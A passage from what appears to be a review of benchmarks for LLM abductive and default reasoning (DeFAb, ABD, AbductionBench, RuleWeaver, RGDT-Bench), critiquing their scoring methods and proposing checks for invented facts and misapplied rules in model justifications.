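Cooper and Velasquez give 65% as the best model's result. Their introduction attributes it to Level 2, but their detailed results show that it belongs to Level 3, where it is the average of two scores, 37.1% and 92.9%. The best score at Level 2 is 79.3%. A logic solver gets every item right in under 50 microseconds. Its accuracy is expected, since it runs the same procedure that generated the items, but its speed shows that they take very little computation.

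Step-by-step reasoning lowered every model's score at Level 2 but raised the scores of three of the four models at Level 3. The prompts probably explain part of GPT-5.2's large rise. The direct prompt for Level 3 reuses phrasing from the lower levels, so it may not make clear that the answer should be a new rule. In a harder set of Level 3 items, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically answered the direct prompt with a fact. For example, when asked for the exception that stops Opus the bird from flying, they replied that Opus is a bird, which would be a sensible reply to a Level 1 item.

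Unreadable answers also make up a large part of the failures. The scoring program couldn't extract a rule from 80.9% of Kimi K2.5's replies at Level 3, but 72.5% of the replies it could read were correct. Cooper and Velasquez tried to separate format from reasoning by requiring a fixed output format. They report that Kimi K2.5's step-by-step score rose from 27.6% to 60.0%, but also that 68.6% of the same 35 replies contained no readable answer. These two figures can't both be shares of all 35 replies, because they add up to more than 100%, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

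The models rarely wrote exceptions that were too broad, which is the mistake the conservativity condition is meant to catch. For each of the four models, the share of Level 3 answers that removed the wrong prediction equals the share that did so without losing any correct ones.

### The same theory in four wordings

DeFAb presents each item in four ways: as English prose, as structured text that mixes English with logical notation, as program code with English comments, and as code alone. Its main measure is a model's lowest accuracy across the four. On Level 2, this is 23.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 15.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.1% for GPT-5.2 and 7.8% for Kimi K2.5. The next table, which combines the levels and prompts, shows that English prose is responsible for these low scores.

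| Model | English prose | Structured text | Code with comments | Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B) | 21.5% | 85.6% | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 87.0% | 91.1% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 75.1% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.6% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 75.6% |

Cooper and Velasquez conclude that the models match surface patterns in the formal versions and do not reliably reason with defaults. But a simpler explanation for the collapse is that the scoring program, which must turn each answer back into a formal rule, does this badly for English prose. When they ran the program on the correct answers in English prose, it recovered 34% of those in biology, 12% in materials science and none in law. It recovered all of the correct answers in the other three wordings.

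The recovery rate for prose, weighted by the number of Level 2 items in each field, is about 13%, so a model that answered every item correctly in the benchmark's own English would get about that score. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, presumably because models sometimes phrase their answers in ways that are easier for the program to read.

The error counts support the same conclusion. The program could read only 17% of the replies to prose items, compared with 71% of the replies to code-only items. Among the replies it could read, 91% were correct for prose and 92% for code. These figures give no sign that the models reason worse in English, but they don't prove that wording makes no difference, because the readable replies might be to easier items.

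Cooper and Velasquez acknowledge the problem and call their headline figures conservative, but the prose results are better described as uninformative. The problem is easy to fix at Level 2, because the model chooses from a list and could reply with a candidate's number. Sun and Saparov ran a cleaner test of wording on InAbHyD. They had GPT-4o rewrite the items in more natural English, checked 200 of the rewrites by hand, and found only minor differences in accuracy.

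DeFAb provides better evidence that models depend on familiar vocabulary. Cooper and Velasquez made 35 Level 3 items with the same structure as the originals but with invented words such as "zorbic". They checked that these words do not occur in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. All four models did worse on the new items, by 13.6 points on average. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65.0% to 52.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 16.4% to 2.1%.

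The invented items had gone through an extra step that added any facts the rules needed. When the researchers applied this step to the original items too, the average gap grew to 19.4 points. They used only the formal wordings here, so the trouble with reading English answers doesn't explain the gap. Memorised facts about real animals and laws may account for much of it, but unfamiliar words could also make the reasoning harder. With 35 items, the size of any one model's gap is uncertain.

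### One definition of the exceptions for several worlds

DeFAb's exceptions have to repair a single theory. In ABD, a single exception rule has to work in several worlds at once. Each world has 9 to 12 objects, two properties and two relations, all with neutral names such as P and R. A typical default rule has the form

∀x (A(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → C(x)).

Under this rule, every object that meets condition A also meets condition C, unless it is abnormal (Ab). Some objects in the worlds break the rule. The model has to write a formula α(x) that defines which objects are abnormal.

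As a simplified example, suppose the default rule is that every red object points to a blue one. Only two objects break this rule, a in the first world and c in the second, and each touches another object. The model could then define an object as abnormal if it touches something, or in symbols α(x) = ∃z Touches(x, z).

A formula α is valid in a world if the default rule, with α in place of Ab, is consistent with the world's facts. The solver Z3 checks this, and a correct answer must be valid in every world the model was given. The formula about touching passes because it exempts both a and c. A formula that made everything abnormal would also pass, so validity alone isn't enough.

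Batzoglou therefore counts the exceptions. The cost of a formula in a world is the number of objects it marks as abnormal. The solver also computes the smallest number of exceptions that would repair the world, and the gap is the difference, added up over the worlds:

Gap(α) = Σ [cost of α in W − minimum cost in W], over all worlds W.

If the second world also contains an object d that touches something without breaking the rule, the formula marks three objects across the two worlds, although two would be enough, so its gap is 1.

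The gap can make a good formula look wasteful, because the solver can choose the exceptions in each world separately to find the minimum, while the model needs one formula for all of them. There may be no formula that achieves the minimum, or only a long one that lists special cases. Batzoglou therefore also measures a formula's length by counting its symbols, with a quantifier and its variable counting as two. The formula about touching has a length of 5.

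ABD comes in three versions, which differ in how they treat unknown facts:

- In the full version, the model sees every fact, and the closed-world assumption applies.
- In the partial version, some relations between objects are unknown. A formula is valid if it works for at least one way of filling them in, and its cost is the lowest possible.
- In the skeptical version, a formula must work for every way of filling in the unknown relations, and its cost is the highest possible.

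If we don't know whether c touches anything, the formula about touching is still valid in the partial version, because c might touch something and so count as abnormal. The formula fails in the skeptical version, because c might touch nothing, in which case c breaks the default rule without being an exception.

Batzoglou tested eleven models on 600 items. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 4.1 Fast gave valid formulas most often. The best of these marked about 1 to 1.5 more objects per world than the solver's minimum, with formulas somewhat over ten symbols long. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum, but its formulas were much longer and less often valid.

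### Explanations that fail on new cases

Batzoglou then tried each formula on worlds the model hadn't seen. The two Gemini models show how much this matters.

| Model | Valid in the given worlds | Valid in new worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.8% | 50.0% |

The main kind of failure depends on the version. In the full and partial versions, formulas mainly became wasteful, and the number of extra exceptions roughly doubled. In the skeptical version, many formulas that had worked in the given worlds became invalid, though those that stayed valid gained fewer extra exceptions. GPT-5.4's formulas stayed valid less often than the leading group's. This fits the idea that a long formula can keep the gap small by describing the given objects case by case, without capturing what the exceptions have in common.

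Some drop on new worlds is unavoidable, because a few small worlds often fit several formulas equally well, and even a perfect reasoner could pick one that later fails. The task is to repair the given worlds with few exceptions, and the items have no hidden correct formula to recover. To measure how much of the drop is due to the models, a symbolic program could search for the short formula that needs the fewest exceptions in the same given worlds, then try it on the new ones. Batzoglou points out that such programs could be tested too, but evaluates only language models.

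The same uncertainty affects InAbHyD and DeFAb, which don't test answers on new cases. In one InAbHyD item, Sharon, Raymond and Nicole are gergits, all gergits are dalpists, and all three are moderate. The reference answer is "Every gergit is moderate". "Every dalpist is moderate" also explains the observations with one assumption, so the quality formula would give it the same score. The reference answer is more cautious because it makes no claim about other dalpists, but caution is a different virtue from using few assumptions.

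DeFAb's bear theory has the same problem at Level 2. Cooper and Velasquez reject "Mammals hibernate" as too broad, but every mammal in the theory is a bear, so this rule leads to the same conclusions as "Bears hibernate" and a solver check would accept both. If the theory also included a wolf that stays active all winter, the broader rule would need one more exception, and the narrower rule would do better on a count like ABD's.

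Missing-fact items mostly avoid the problem of overly broad answers. For example, "The squirrel is smart" implies nothing about whether the leopard is smart.

### Several faults at once

Explanations with several parts are also harder for models than long explanations with one part. Cooper and Velasquez made a harder set of 235 Level 3 items, including 100 with proofs at least five steps long and 100 with two or three wrong predictions to fix together. The scores below are for items written in code, with a prompt to reason step by step.

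| Model | Long proofs | Several wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B) | 98.9% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.0% | 9.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored near zero mostly because of format. It usually identified the chain of rules behind the wrong prediction in its reasoning traces, but 94% of the traces ended without an exception that the program could read. DeepSeek-R1 had almost no trouble with length, but it failed about 40% of the items with several faults.

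Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, found a similar weakness when the missing explanation is a change to a rule. Their benchmark, Elenchos, gives the model a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal notation for computing with functions), and a second version whose rules may differ. The model must decide whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones. Models often noticed that the system behaved differently but couldn't identify the cause. When several changes interacted, models often found only some of them.

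## Detecting invented facts in a justification

A solver check accepts the answer "Dax is old" whatever justification the model gives. To find invented facts, a checker has to determine where each statement in the justification comes from. This is easier for missing-fact items than for most texts, because the theory is short and a logic program can list everything that follows from it.

### A checking procedure

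1. Label the facts and rules in the item. Ask the model to cite the labels, declare exactly one hypothesis and draw one conclusion per step.
2. Split the justification into single statements. "Dax is wet and old, so Dax is grey" contains three.
3. Add the declared hypothesis to the theory and let a logic program list everything that follows. Mark each statement as given (the theory states it), hypothesis, derived (it is on the program's list) or none of these. A statement that is none of these is an invented fact.
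4. Delete the invented facts. Then test whether the target still follows from the hypothesis and the facts and rules that the justification cites.

The test in step 4 has to ignore any part of the theory that the justification doesn't cite. With the whole theory it would just repeat the solver check, and every correct answer would pass. Write F for the given facts that the justification cites, R for the rules it cites, h for the hypothesis, I for the invented facts and Q for the target. The argument depends on its invented facts if

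F ∪ R ∪ {h} ∪ I ⊨ Q, but F ∪ R ∪ {h} ⊭ Q.

If the target follows without the invented facts (I), the justification doesn't need them. If it doesn't follow even with them, the justification has some other fault, such as a missing step.

A justification may mention the target as the fact to be explained, but must not use it as a premise. When the hypothesis is correct, the target, "Dax is slow", is on the program's list, so a checker that compared premises only against that list would wrongly accept it.

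Labelling the facts and rules makes many invented facts easy to detect. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a suitable format, in which each step has an identifier, a list of the premises or earlier steps it relies on, a single conclusion and the name of the inference rule. If a model cites fact F3 when the item has only two facts, a program can catch the error by looking up the label, without interpreting any English.

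### Two justifications for Dax

The Dax item has two facts, F1 (Dax is wet) and F2 (Dax is cold), and five rules. Wet and old things are grey (R1), grey and cold things are slow (R2), tired things are old (R3), heavy and loud things are slow (R4), and tired things are not wet (R5). Here are two justifications for the answer "Dax is old":

- Sound: "Suppose Dax is old. Dax is wet (F1), so Dax is grey (R1). Dax is cold (F2), so Dax is slow (R2)."
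- Faulty: "Dax is tired (F3), so Dax is old (R3). Dax is wet (F1), so Dax is grey (R1). Dax is cold (F2), so Dax is slow (R2). The missing fact is that Dax is old."

With "Dax is old" added, the program's list contains five statements: Dax is wet, cold, old, grey and slow.

| Statement | Sound justification | Faulty justification |
|---|---|---|
| Dax is tired | Does not appear | None of these: invented |
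| Dax is old | Hypothesis | Hypothesis |
| Dax is wet | Given | Given |
| Dax is grey | Derived | Derived |
| Dax is cold | Given | Given |
| Dax is slow | Derived | Derived |

Deleting "Dax is tired" from the faulty justification leaves "Dax is old" in place as the declared hypothesis, and the remaining steps still lead to "slow". The invented fact is unnecessary, but it is also misleading, because a reader who believed it would think that the theory already implies that Dax is old and that no fact is missing. The invented fact also contradicts F1 by R5.

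In other cases the whole argument depends on invented facts: "Suppose Dax is old. Dax is heavy and loud, so Dax is slow (R4)." The answer is still correct and passes the solver check. But without the two invented facts, "heavy" and "loud", only the hypothesis and R4 remain, and "slow" doesn't follow from them.

### How graders assessed early models

Xu and colleagues assessed explanations as well as answers. Ten graduate students read the replies of three early models and judged whether each explanation was logically correct, whether it was complete (included everything needed to infer the right answer), and whether it contained unnecessary material. These models are now of historical interest, but the results show that such scores are easy to misread. The table gives the figures for AbductionRules as shares of all items.

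| Model | Worked examples in prompt | Right answer | Right answer, correct explanation | Right answer, complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| text-davinci-003 | Three | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | None | 23.3% | 20.5% | 13.0% |
| ChatGPT | Three | 29.8% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Bard | None | 71% | 65% | 57% |
| Bard | Three | 22% | 18% | 10% |

Without examples, text-davinci-003 gave the right answer in 75% of cases. The graders found a correct explanation behind every right answer, but a third of these explanations left something out. As a result, only 50% of cases had a right answer with a correct and complete explanation, and the gap came from omissions rather than invented reasons.

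The 0% with three examples isn't evidence of invention either. Each example in the prompt gives a context, an observation and the missing fact, but no justification, so the model probably learned to leave the justification out. Consistent with this, the share of ChatGPT's replies with unnecessary material fell from 42.4% to 0.5% when the prompt included three examples.

ProofWriter provides better evidence that a model can give a right answer with a bad explanation, because the prompt without examples asked for a simple explanation as well as the missing fact. ChatGPT gave the right answer in 11.6% of its replies, but only 5.5% of its replies had both a right answer and a correct explanation.

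The graders also recorded what was wrong with faulty explanations. Across fourteen datasets covering all kinds of reasoning, 27.46% of the faulty explanations contained evidence that contradicted the context or could not be verified from it. Xu and colleagues call this hallucination. In 33.26%, the model picked the wrong facts or ignored necessary ones.

For abduction, Xu and colleagues give a heat map and a ranking. Bard hallucinated the most, as it did in the other kinds of reasoning, and text-davinci-003 hallucinated the least, with ChatGPT a close second. Overall, hallucination was more common in deductive tasks than in abductive or inductive ones. The 27.46% figure is a share of faulty explanations, so it doesn't give the share of all explanations that contain an invented fact.

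The definition also fits abduction badly, because even a correct missing fact can't be verified from the context. The graders presumably made an exception for the answer, but the published definition doesn't include one.

Xu and colleagues print some replies that contain clear inventions. In the AbductionRules item where the missing fact is that Dave is sad, text-davinci-003 replied that Dave is rough because he is bad, poor and strong. The theory lists Dave as bad and poor, but it lists only Gary as strong. The reply also cites a rule that blends two real ones, and it states no hypothesis.

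Bard's reply to the same item lists nine traits for Dave, only three of which are in the theory. One of the other six, "sad", is the right answer, but Bard presents all nine as evident from the text. Even if we count "sad" as the hypothesis, the other five are invented facts.

On one ProofWriter item, Bard quoted "The cat chases the squirrel" as a given fact, although the theory contains no such sentence. It then concluded that the item must contain a mistake, because a cat that likes the squirrel wouldn't chase it.

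*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) reports fabricated premises in another rule-based task, where models had to supply the premises behind a syllogistic conclusion. The models sometimes listed more premises than necessary, but this was harmless because a prover could still build a proof. When they failed, they set up the wrong type of syllogism and made up premises to make the inference work. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) calls such behaviour "ungrounded reasoning".

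### Automating the check

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar procedure. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates each step of a written argument into logic. A solver then tests whether the step contradicts or follows from what the argument has established so far. If it does neither, the language model looks for a supporting premise in the source text or in common sense. If the step still doesn't follow, the program marks it as ungrounded. The program has separate marks for contradictions and for steps it can't translate.

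They tested the program on ProofWriter's deduction questions, where 75.8% of the answers were right. Of the written arguments, 45.2% passed the check, and 94.1% of those had the right answer. An argument that passes is therefore likely to have the right answer, but failing is only weak evidence of a wrong one, because about 61% of the arguments that failed also had the right answer. An argument could fail because it contained an invented fact, or only because the program couldn't translate a step. The 94.1% figure measures whether the final answers were right, not whether each statement had support, so it doesn't show how well the program finds invented facts.

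Anyone using this program on missing-fact items would have to stop it from adding common-sense premises. Otherwise it might add "Old things are tired" as common sense, and the invented fact about Dax would then count as derived. On ProofWriter, a judge model rated 90.5% of the common-sense premises acceptable, but a premise can be acceptable in general without belonging to the theory.

The program can also invent facts. According to the judge model, 96.4% of the premises that the program attributed to the ProofWriter text came from it. The other 3.6% are examples of the error the program is supposed to catch. When the theory is already in logical form, as it is for generated items, a checker can read the premises directly and avoid this problem.

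An example from Feng and colleagues shows how easily an unsupported statement can be mistaken for a contradicted one. Charlie was born in 2005, and a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, so he is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that the program would report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with this. But the two statements are compatible, since both are true if Charlie is 14. "Charlie is at most 15" only lacks support, so the correct mark is "ungrounded". Similarly, in the Dax item, "Dax is not cold" contradicts the theory, while "Dax is heavy" only lacks support.

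### Trace measures in AbductionBench

AbductionBench provides evidence about 2026 models, but its measures cover more than invented facts. Salimi and colleagues had one judge model split each reasoning trace into steps, copying the text exactly, and then had a reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b, assess them. Two of the benchmark's measures concern unsupported content.

The first, prior knowledge, is the share of steps that rely on a non-trivial fact from outside the question. The judge's instructions exempt steps that merely name a hypothesis, which is sensible for abduction. But they don't require the judge to check whether the outside fact is true or whether the task allows it, so a doctor's knowledge of what a blood test indicates counts the same as a made-up property of Dax.

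For three of the larger models, the average was 0.44 in traces with a right answer and 0.45 in traces with a wrong one. These averages pool datasets that require background knowledge, such as medical diagnosis, with datasets in which the theory should supply every fact needed, so they don't show that invented facts are harmless. Separate figures for ProofWriter and NeuLR would be more informative.

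The other measure, unresolved contradiction, is the share of steps that conflict with a later step with no acknowledgment in the trace. If the model corrects itself, the judge counts this as backtracking instead. Unresolved contradictions were already more common in the first steps of traces that ended in wrong answers, before the models had considered their final answer. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign in a trace that the answer will be wrong.

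This measure would miss many invented facts. "Dax is heavy" doesn't conflict with anything in the theory, so a model could repeat it throughout without contradicting itself. "Dax is tired" conflicts with "Dax is wet", but only through R5, so the judge would have to apply that rule itself to find the conflict.

Salimi and colleagues also found that, within datasets, accuracy tended to be lower when traces were longer. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when its trace had two steps and 53.1% when it had eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. But very short traces weren't always best. Gemma 4 31B scored 18.4% with one step and 78.6% with six.

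A longer trace gives a model more chances to invent something, but harder items also take more steps, and Salimi and colleagues present the result only as an association. Each model answered every item several times, so one could compare its longer and shorter traces on the same item. If the longer ones were still worse, item difficulty couldn't be the reason.

### Errors by the judge

All these trace measures depend on the judge model. Salimi and colleagues read random samples of its output and revised its instructions, but they did not evaluate it systematically or report full agreement figures. One of their examples suggests that the judge's scores can be wrong. A murder mystery introduces a suspect called Homer as a janitor and later calls him the victim's financial adviser. Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed the discrepancy and tried to resolve it, and the judge scored that step as harmful. The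 contradiction is in the story, although Salimi and colleagues discuss the step under the heading of hallucination.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models find errors in other models' reasoning. It used 600 items from PRMBench, a benchmark that includes redundant steps, invalid steps and missing conditions.

| Model used as checker | Steps judged correctly | First faulty step found |
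|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 81% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70% | 61% |

If a checker judges 80% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it judges all four steps of a four-step justification correctly only 41% of the time. Telling the checkers the correct final answer barely helped, changing none of these figures by more than two points.

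Ling and colleagues also had the models write their own reasoning for 500 problems, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Including the answer changed faithfulness scores by at most 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale in each of the four datasets. This suggests that a model may still give bad reasons when it is given the right answer, although the problems came from reading, inference and arithmetic datasets, not missing-fact items.

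Stronger models can be much better checkers, but their accuracy varies with the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models looked for errors in proofs whose steps cite labelled premises and lemmas. In one variant, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy dropped from 93% to 75% and GPT-5.2's fell to 64%, while the two best Gemini models hardly changed. DeepSeek 3 and Grok 3 scored 100% on one test by never reporting an error.

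A fair test of a checker therefore needs both sound and faulty justifications. For missing-fact items, a program can write a sound proof, then make a faulty copy by inserting a statement that doesn't follow from the given rules and facts. It should insert some statements that the argument depends on and some that it doesn't need, because a checker may be better at finding one kind than the other.

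### Harmless background and missing steps

Even a perfect logic program can be too strict about harmless additions such as "The crocodile is an animal". Some tasks require background knowledge. In one of the deductive datasets that Xu and colleagues used, one question is whether jazz can express feelings, and the reference explanation relies on the common-sense fact that jazz is music. If their definition of hallucination were applied literally, that fact would count as a hallucination.

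*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) deals with problems that can't be solved without extra premises. A language model proposes statements, tests each for common sense and relevance, and adds those that pass until a solver can settle the question. In the Dax item, by contrast, an extra premise isn't acceptable just because it is plausible. A benchmark designer can list harmless additions in advance, such as that every named creature is an animal, and report invented facts that the argument depends on separately from those it doesn't.

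A checker can also mistake a skipped step for an invented fact. The justification "Suppose Dax is old. Dax is grey and cold, so Dax is slow" doesn't explain why Dax is grey. The theory doesn't state that Dax is grey, so a checker that only compared the text with the stated facts would label it invented. But it is on the logic program's list of derivable facts, so the justification should be marked incomplete.

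ChatGPT made a similar jump in the ProofWriter item about the cat and the squirrel. It concluded that the tiger likes the bear from the given fact that the tiger likes the squirrel. This conclusion follows from two rules in the theory, although it looks invented. Under those rules, anything that likes the squirrel is round, and anything round likes the bear. Every other statement about the animals in the reply is also given or derivable, including ChatGPT's proposed missing fact, "The squirrel is round". The answer is wrong because that fact already follows from the theory, so adding it changes nothing.

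Which statements count as derived also depends on the program's logic. In classical logic, "Dax is wet" and "Tired things are not wet" imply that Dax is not tired, but a prover that only applies rules forwards would mark this valid inference as an invented fact. A classical solver avoids this error, but only if the hypothesis is consistent with the theory. Otherwise every statement would follow from them, and none would count as invented.

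The procedure works best on a justification that the model writes after it has found its answer. A reasoning trace may include "Perhaps Dax is heavy" as one of several ideas that the model tries and drops, and flagging it would penalise the model for considering possibilities. Salimi and colleagues caution that a written trace is not a direct record of how the model computed its answer. An invented fact in a justification shows that the written argument is unsound, but the model may have found the answer in some other way.

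## Checking that rules are cited and applied consistently

A justification can misuse the rules even when it contains no invented facts. In the Dax item, things that are both wet and old are grey (R1), and things that are both grey and cold are slow (R2). The argument "Dax is cold, so Dax is slow by R2" uses only a given fact, but R2 also requires Dax to be grey. Five checks cover the ways a justification can misuse rules.

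| Check | Example of a failure | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cited rule exists | "Dax is slow by R7." | The item has only five rules. |
| The justification restates the rule accurately | "By R1, old things are grey." | R1 also requires the thing to be wet. |
| The rule's conditions hold | "By R4, Dax is slow." | Nothing establishes that Dax is heavy or loud. |
| The justification cites every rule it needs | "Suppose Dax is old. Then Dax is slow by R2." | Without R1, nothing shows that Dax is grey. |
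| The final answer agrees with the cited rules | "If Dax is old, Dax is grey (R1) and so slow (R2). The missing fact is that Dax is tired." | R1 and R2 don't lead from "tired" to "slow". |

If the facts and rules in the justification are labelled, a program can run all five checks. It looks up each label, turns each restated rule into a formula and compares that formula with the original rule. It accepts a condition if it appears in the theory, was established in an earlier step or is the model's declared hypothesis. The test for arguments that depend on invented facts also detects a missing rule, because it uses only what the justification cites. Comparing the citations with a fixed list would be simpler but would reject valid arguments that derive the target from other facts or rules.

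The program checks the final answer by comparing it with the hypothesis used in the argument. The solver check can't replace this comparison because, without a consistency condition, it accepts "Dax is tired". That answer works through R3 (tired things are old), but the argument in the table doesn't cite R3 and so gives no reason for the answer.

Ordinary documents are harder to check because their rules have no exact logical form. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, looks up each cited law in a database to see whether it exists, but uses a language model as judge for its other two checks on laws. The judge gave nearly identical scores in two runs, so it is consistent, but its scores could still be wrong.

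### Finding rules and applying them

In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the relevant rules in a large collection and apply them. They extracted simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and books. A language model then made each rule more complicated in five rounds, for example by adding a condition, reversing the meaning or attaching an exception. The finished rules average 71 words. Each of the 96 scenarios needs five rules, which the tested model receives in a set of 200.

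The benchmark has three scores. The first, recall, is the share of the five needed rules whose identifiers appear in the answer, which a program can count. The second is the share of cited rules that the answer applies correctly, as scored by a judge model. The third is a quality score of up to 100 points, for which the judge model gives full points or none on each of nine criteria. The table shows results for five of the eleven models, on scenarios whose rules all come from one kind of document.

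| Model | Needed rules cited | Cited rules applied correctly | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 74.6% | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 71.3% | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 70.4% | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.9% | 55.1% | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 65.0% | 47.4% | 29.7 |

Kimi K2.6 cited more of the needed rules than any of the other ten models, but its quality score is far below GPT-5.5's. Across scenarios, quality correlates at 0.66 with correct application and only 0.20 with recall of the needed rules. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since the same judge assessed both quality and application, while a program counted the citations.

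A separate test shows that the large collection is only part of the difficulty. When MiniMax M2.7 was given only the five rules it needed, it cited 84.8% of them and correctly applied 56.2% of the rules it cited. With all 200 rules, these figures were 58.5% and 45.3%.

An answer can cite every needed rule and still apply one incorrectly. Fewer than 30% of answers cited all five needed rules, and the judge found an application error in 65.6% of those. The average quality score also fell as chains of reasoning got longer, from 68.1 when the longest chain had two steps to 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four.

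Models succeeded least often on rules with exceptions (34.6%). In one case, unpaid fees accrue interest unless there is an effective written agreement to hold off collecting them. In the scenario, there is only an email promising to draft one, so the exception doesn't apply and interest accrues. The model identified the lack of a written agreement but concluded that no interest was due, which reverses the exception.

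Yu and colleagues conclude that models are especially brittle on exceptions, but the margin is small. Averaging their results by model gives 35.7% for rules with a reversed meaning and 36.7% for rules with an added condition. The comparison also doesn't isolate exceptions, because every rule with an exception had already been changed in four other ways, and a model could fail by misreading one of those changes. The default rules in DeFAb test exceptions more directly.

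Models did much better on the form and sources of their answers than on the reasoning. In 91.2% of answers, the judge found no facts from outside the scenario and rules. In 82.8%, it found that the citations followed the required format, with genuine identifiers placed where the answer applied each rule. Only 37.9% of answers met the criterion for applying rules correctly to the facts, and 14.2% followed the reference chain of steps.

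These results are compatible because a model can meet the two easier criteria and still misread its source. An answer to the question about unpaid fees can cite the right rule in the right place, mention only facts from the scenario and still get the exception backwards. The argument "Dax is cold, so Dax is slow by R2" would also meet both criteria.

The 14.2% probably overstates how often the reasoning fails, since a single departure from the reference chain can lose an answer all the points for following it. The judge also agreed less closely with human markers than two humans did with each other, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 compared with 0.94 to 0.98 on total scores for four of the models. Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so these scores don't show what the models can do with time to reason.

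### Right decisions with faulty justifications

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, compared models' decisions with the reasons they gave. The benchmark has four tracks:

- Policy: whether a policy applies to someone, such as whether a buyer can reclaim value added tax.
- Contract: whether the clauses of a contract support a statement about it.
- Regulation: whether someone meets an administrative rule, such as a condition for a benefit.
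- Transaction: whether a basketball trade complies with the National Basketball Association's collective bargaining agreement.

Six models answered 904 prompts 16 times each. A language model extracted the claims from each reasoning trace without seeing the reference, and a program then compared those claims with the reference. A justification counted as complete only if it used the required rules, judged every required condition correctly, supported those judgments with evidence, combined them properly and reached the right decision. Human experts agreed with the automatic labels on 87% of a sample.

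| Model | Right decision | Complete justification | Right decisions with an incomplete justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B) | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B) | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |

The last column averages 40.2%, but it includes some right decisions with valid reasoning. In one contract item, the decision must be negative if the contract contradicts any of three conditions. A model judged all three correctly and decided "negative" because the contract contradicted one of them. This argument is valid, but the program marked it incomplete because the model didn't explain how the other two conditions affected the decision.

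Without the requirement to combine the judgments explicitly, the average is still 35.7%. That figure includes omissions that may not affect the argument, because a model must judge every required condition even when one settles the matter. Similarly, a valid argument about Dax doesn't need to explain why R4 fails. In a separate run, asking the models for full coverage only reduced the average from 40.1% to 38.1% in free prose and to 38.8% when they filled in a form.

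In a case about benefits, the model treated a condition as established when the case file didn't mention it, which is a more serious fault than an omission. The rule requires both treatment for a disability and a likely discharge because of it. The applicant's father served in the army and lost a leg, but the file doesn't mention treatment or discharge. The model wrote that he "lost a leg, likely discharged". It then decided that the evidence was insufficient, which matches the reference decision.

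The decision is right regardless of the assumption about discharge, because both conditions must hold and the evidence of treatment is missing too. If the file had recorded treatment, the same assumption could have led the model to approve the claim without evidence of a likely discharge. Checking only the decisions would not reveal this risk.

The case is less clear than an invented fact about Dax. Losing a leg is some reason to expect a discharge, and the rule requires only that discharge was likely. Zhao and colleagues hold that the evidence does not establish even that. Three judge models missed the problem, assigning probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98 to the justification being complete. One, Qwen3.5 27B, wrote that the trace assessed all the rule's conditions.

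Judges also did badly across the test set. When the decisions were right, the best of 18 judges ranked a complete justification above an incomplete one only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models in the comparison, scored 56%.

In another case, a model misread the scope of a contract clause. The clause protects commercial secrets and other confidential information that someone has designated as confidential. The question was whether all confidential information needs an express designation. The reference decision was no, because the requirement applies only to the second category. The model also applied it to commercial secrets and decided that there was insufficient evidence.

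This error amounts to misstating a rule. The clause can be written formally as two rules: commercial secrets are protected, and other confidential information is protected if someone designates it as confidential. The model in effect added the second rule's condition to the first. A program could detect this change in a generated item, but in a contract someone must first decide which words "designated as confidential" modifies.

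In the tax question, the buyer uses a computer only privately and so cannot reclaim the tax. The model's reasoning trace correctly led to "no", but its final answer was "yes".

RuleWeaver and RGDT-Bench test how models apply rules to a case, not whether they can supply a missing fact. Their failure rates therefore don't apply to missing-fact items, where the rules are short and exact and a program can check every step. The five checks can still be used on these items if the declared hypothesis is allowed to supply a condition that the theory doesn't establish.

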